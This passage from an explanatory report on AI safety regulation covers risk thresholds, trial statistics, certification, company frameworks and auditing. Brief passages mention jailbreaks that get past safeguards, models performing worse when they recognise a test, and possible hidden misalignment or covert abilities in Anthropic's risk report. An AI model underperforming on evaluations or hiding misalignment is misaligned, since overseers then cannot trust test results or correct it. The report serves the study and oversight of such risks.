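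The best argument for the draft is that it protects companies from arbitrary government power. An administration that could block any model might do so to punish a company it disliked, and Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted. Elected lawmakers would set the severity level in public, and an independent judge would apply it. But a law could provide similar protection by letting the department suspend a model for a few weeks while a court reviews the order, so people are not exposed to the danger in the meantime.

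The draft would also make the level hard to change. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override state laws on advanced AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules. According to TechSpot, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies". After the criticism, the company said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

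In its paper, Microsoft says the law should require government testing before companies release models that advance the frontier, and governments should set the safety standards. It also wants limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, with stricter rules as the systems become more autonomous and capable. For other dangerous capabilities, legislation would give governments powers in advance. Governments would start by demanding information and tests, and could eventually restrict access to computing power or bring the technology under stronger public control.

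Microsoft is more tentative about outright bans, and asks for an evidence-based discussion about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. Graduated powers would let a regulator respond to a moderate risk with a moderate measure, which is an advantage over Anthropic's court test. But officials would need criteria for moving from one measure to the next. Without them, a developer could not predict when extra testing would turn into a restriction on computing power, and a government under pressure from the industry could keep asking for more tests.

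## Turning the level into a test an AI system can pass or fail

Suppose the local council sets the water company's limit at a 1 in 500 yearly chance of an accident. Nobody can check this by watching the plant, because an agent twice as dangerous as the limit allows would probably still run for a century without an accident. The engineers need something they can count in a trial of a few weeks, and a threshold for acting on the count.

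### From an acceptable level to a trigger

An indicator is the quantity the engineers count, and a trigger is the figure at which they must act. They get both from their causal model of an accident. In that model, staff and the laboratory together miss one in 1,000 dangerous doses, so the agent could set two dangerous doses a year without breaking the council's limit.

| Step | At the water plant |
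|---|---|
| Acceptable level | At most a 1 in 500 chance of an accident per year |
| Indicator | Dangerous doses that the agent sets, before anyone checks them |
| Highest value that meets the limit | Two per year |
| Safety margin | Half of that value |
| Trigger | More than one per year |
| Required safeguard | A valve that blocks at least nine in ten dangerous doses |

The company writes down the safeguard before the trial, so everyone knows what a bad result will lead to.

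The existing safeguards need a test too. If staff overlook one dangerous dose in ten instead of one in 50, an agent that sets one such dose a year has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an accident. The plant then exceeds the limit even though the agent has not changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* therefore expects AI developers to pair each measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For a model that could help with cyberattacks, the first might be the share of simulated intrusions it completes, and the second might be the share of jailbreaks (attempts to make the model ignore its safeguards) that succeed. If the model reaches the trigger and the safeguards fall short, the developer should pause until the safeguards improve.

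### Safety margins and the EU Code of Practice

The engineers halved the permitted number of doses because their estimates could be wrong and the plant could change. AI developers need a margin for the same reasons, and because a model can gain abilities after testing when users connect it to new tools.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires such a margin. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models that pose systemic risks. For each of four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The signatory must also justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable,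 and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

The margin must allow for later gains in ability, for tests that missed something, and for people getting around the safeguards. But the Code does not specify the acceptable level or the size of the margin. Two signatories could both decide that a model becomes dangerous when it completes half of a set of simulated attacks. One could act at 40% and the other at 10%, and each could call its margin appropriate.

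Test data can help set the size of the margin. For example, Anterola and colleagues cite a gain of up to 59% for agents with ten times the computing budget. If a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 16 steps of a simulated attack, and attackers can use the larger budget, a developer that tests with the smaller one should act at about ten steps. This gap accounts only for the difference in budget, so the full margin should be larger.

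### How many trials a test needs

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, this is about 5%, so 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate.

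| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

If the water company's agent sets a dose every hour, it sets 8,760 a year. To show with 95% confidence that it sets at most one dangerous dose a year, it must get through about 26,000 simulated doses without a dangerous one. System A, which sets about one dangerous dose a year, has only a 5% chance of passing. Because of the added margin and the 95% confidence requirement, the company will almost certainly have to fit the valve, even though the engineers' best guess of 1 in 1,000 is well inside the council's limit.

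A system much safer than the limit can also fail the test. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials, a system that fails once in 10,000 trials still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The developer could instead plan a test of about 4,750 trials that allows one failure, which this system would pass 92% of the time.

The developer must choose the test in advance and report every attempt. A system exactly at the limit passes the 3,000-trial test 5% of the time, so a developer that ran the test 14 times without reporting the failures would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

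### Statistical certification

*Bounding the Black Box* builds a certification scheme on this kind of reasoning. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Engineers then test whether the system does. Separating the two stages stops the engineers from adjusting the rate to suit the result. Anyone can repeat the test, because it does not require access to the model's internals.

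The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system. Engineers start with a picture in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, then add thousands of small random disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens. Each time, they record the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, before or after rescaling, they use it to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a mistake. They repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add an allowance for sampling error.

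The bell curve makes it possible to estimate failures that are too rare to observe, but it may be wrong at the extremes. In one comparison, the method gave 94.44% where exhaustive testing gave 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

The example nevertheless adopts aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per hour, and reports no test data. To calculate how many samples are needed, the paper recommends Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one. For 99% confidence at that rate, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, which would take 73 years to test at a billion pictures per second. The limit is also stated per hour, while the method tests single pictures, so a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need a failure rate of about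 1 in 10^14 per picture. The method is much more practical for a limit of 1 in 1,000 per picture, which requires about 2.3 million pictures.

All these calculations depend on several assumptions:

- One trial's result does not affect another's. A thousand nearly identical pictures count for much less than a thousand different ones.
- The trials resemble real use, in the same proportions.
- The system stays the same after the test.
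- Testers can recognise a failure when it happens.

An attacker breaks the second assumption. Suppose a chatbot refuses 3,000 randomly chosen requests for help with a cyberattack, but one wording in a million gets past its safeguards. The test will almost certainly miss that wording, but an attacker can search for it, use it every time and post it online. The failure rate for anyone who copies it is then close to 100%. For this reason, the paper's certificate does not cover attackers.

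A change of use has a similar effect. If engineers tested System A on summer river water, the result is weak evidence of how it will perform when a flood fills the river with mud. The paper requires a new test after any material change, and suggests a monitor that switches to a safe mode when conditions leave the tested range. At the plant, the monitor could hand control back to staff.

Language models are harder to certify, even without attackers. The paper cites evidence that small changes in wording can switch leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the results often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. Certification therefore suits a dosing agent or a braking system much better than a public chatbot that someone might misuse.

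### What company thresholds say

The leading developers rely on capability thresholds for misuse. Anterola and colleagues compared how three companies word these thresholds. The table gives a paraphrase of the companies' wording, using a newer version of Anthropic's policy.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons | Models could replace all its research staff, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
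| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help to groups with low to medium resources to add harm on that scale | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

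Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds refer to harm, while OpenAI's refer to ability, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Only the thresholds for AI research contain numbers.

The differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed an entire simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, though Anthropic was free to do so.

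Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. For each threshold, the policy gives Anthropic's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay development in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

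In the firmer first version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing unilaterally, but it does not explain why a company could not say in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. A better explanation is that the tests are immature, although that leaves outsiders with little to check.

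### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could check and companies could tighten. A model reaches the lowest cyber threshold when it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. Higher thresholds would cover finding new software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without help.

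To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. However, one lucky attempt is still enough, because the rule uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is always above zero after a single success. A lack of successes also proves little. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten attempts, and the paper lists its success rate as below 5%. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

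The researchers also estimated how much harm a model at the level of Mythos Preview could add. They divided the estimated $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime among ten kinds of attack. For stolen passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assumed that the model would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimated that the model would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it.

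| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure (public access = 1) | Added harm per year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| The public, through a service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
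| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion |

The researchers adjusted the ten kinds of attack to add up to the $500 billion, and the exposure figures have no source. Some choices make the estimate too low. For example, the estimate includes extra attempts but not the help that existing criminals would get. If the success rate of existing password thieves also rose to 12%, the added harm from that crime would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

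Other choices make the estimate too high. It assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the less skilled attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. For attacks on large companies, the researchers used the simulation's 60% success rate, although multiplying the estimates for each step of an attack gives about 8%. They report this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

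The estimates are compared with the $1 billion in California's SB 53, although they are yearly totals and the law covers single incidents. The estimated harm from public access is far above $1 billion, but the estimate for vetted users depends heavily on how much risk vetting removes. If vetting let through 2% of the public risk, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion a year.

### Why there is no number for biological weapons

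The companies' wording is more similar for biological weapons, where all three have a threshold for helping people with limited expertise or resources. Anterola and colleagues still could not set a number, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no observed rate of attempts or success to check an estimate against.

They looked for a test that still distinguishes between the best models, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole process from planning to attack. No existing test meets all three criteria. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of written knowledge. But a lack of practical skill and access to materials still holds attackers back, and tests cover those obstacles least well.

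Anthropic's trials come closest to such a test. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the doubling that Anthropic had set as a signal. Its testers then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

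Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold, which might apply when AI at least doubles an attacker's estimated chance of success, counting only improvements at the stages that now hold attackers back. Experts have not yet produced the estimates this needs. The researchers were right not to set a threshold without them, because a made-up figure would have looked as solid as the cyber threshold. They also warn that laboratory automation is weakening the practical obstacles, so the lack of a number is no reason to assume the risk is low.

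### A rate-of-progress test for AI research

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses it if, for at least three months, its models improve at least five times faster than a fixed past trend.

This combines two company rules. Anthropic's threshold refers to double the normal rate of progress, which puts a company one year ahead of the trend after a year. OpenAI's refers to five times the normal rate for "several months". After three months at that speed, a company has made 15 months of progress and is also a year ahead.

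The two rules match only over those periods. A company that improved at four times the trend for ten years would never cross the proposed threshold, but it would meet the doubling part of Anthropic's rule within a year. A better common test would measure how far a company has moved ahead of the trend, however long that took.

Anterola and colleagues applied their test to Mythos Preview using a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, which they took from just two Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

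The test also reacts late, because when a model speeds up research, the effect appears in later models. Anthropic's threshold includes progress that the company expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Acting on a forecast gives more warning than waiting for a measured jump, but outsiders cannot reproduce the forecast.

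### Safety cases

When no single test is good enough, a developer can write a safety case. The developer may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop it from causing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. Its section on misaligned models contains eight numbered main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Because the claims are numbered, a critic can dispute one and check whether the conclusion still holds. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

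However, risk claims made in words are hard to compare with a numerical limit. Anthropic calls hidden misalignment of this kind "very unlikely", and says its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If those phrases mean 1% and 60%, the remaining risk is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, the risk is about 2.3%, more than five times as high.

A safety case also works as a test only if someone can reject it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The company's oversight trust can also request a review. November's announcement concerned expected progress, so it may not trigger the mandatory review by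 itself.

### How the company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the most detailed ratings of these policies. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

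Scores for setting a risk tolerance were especially low. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Some companies specified a severity of harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither said what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. No company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping at least 99% of jailbreaks.

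The ratings measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch any dangerous model. SaferAI ranked G42 third and discloses that it helped write the company's framework. The Anthropic score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since rewritten. The overall ranking depends on the weights, but the finding about missing probabilities does not, and readers can check it against the companies' documents.

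### What an auditor can look for

Some triggers have little connection to harm. An auditor can find them by asking for the estimated harm from a model just below the trigger. In the cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, nearly 50 times their $1 billion reference. They say their trigger marks a change in ability and does not depend on the dollar figures. The trigger is therefore a reasonable early warning, but a developer could not use a result below it as evidence that its model is safe.

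Comparing dates can show whether a company changed a threshold after seeing a result. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the specific cyber capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Anthropic's change to its threshold for new biological weapons is less clear-cut. In April 2026 it wrote that, on a literal reading, many models already gave the "significant help" that the threshold described. It changed the wording in May, recorded the change publicly, and explained that the old wording did not match the risk it had in mind. An auditor should still ask which models would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

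A missing margin is easy to spot because the documents give no gap between the trigger and the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in the scale of its models. Anthropic later disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and it dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science was not mature enough to predict the right size. This uncertainty is a reason for a larger margin, so an auditor should ask what replaced the number.

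Weak elicitation means testers did not get a model to show its full ability. In the same disclosure, Anthropic said some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model. An auditor can check such a judgement by rerunning a sample of the tests with standard techniques and more computing power. If the scores rise by more than the safety margin, the model has not passed.
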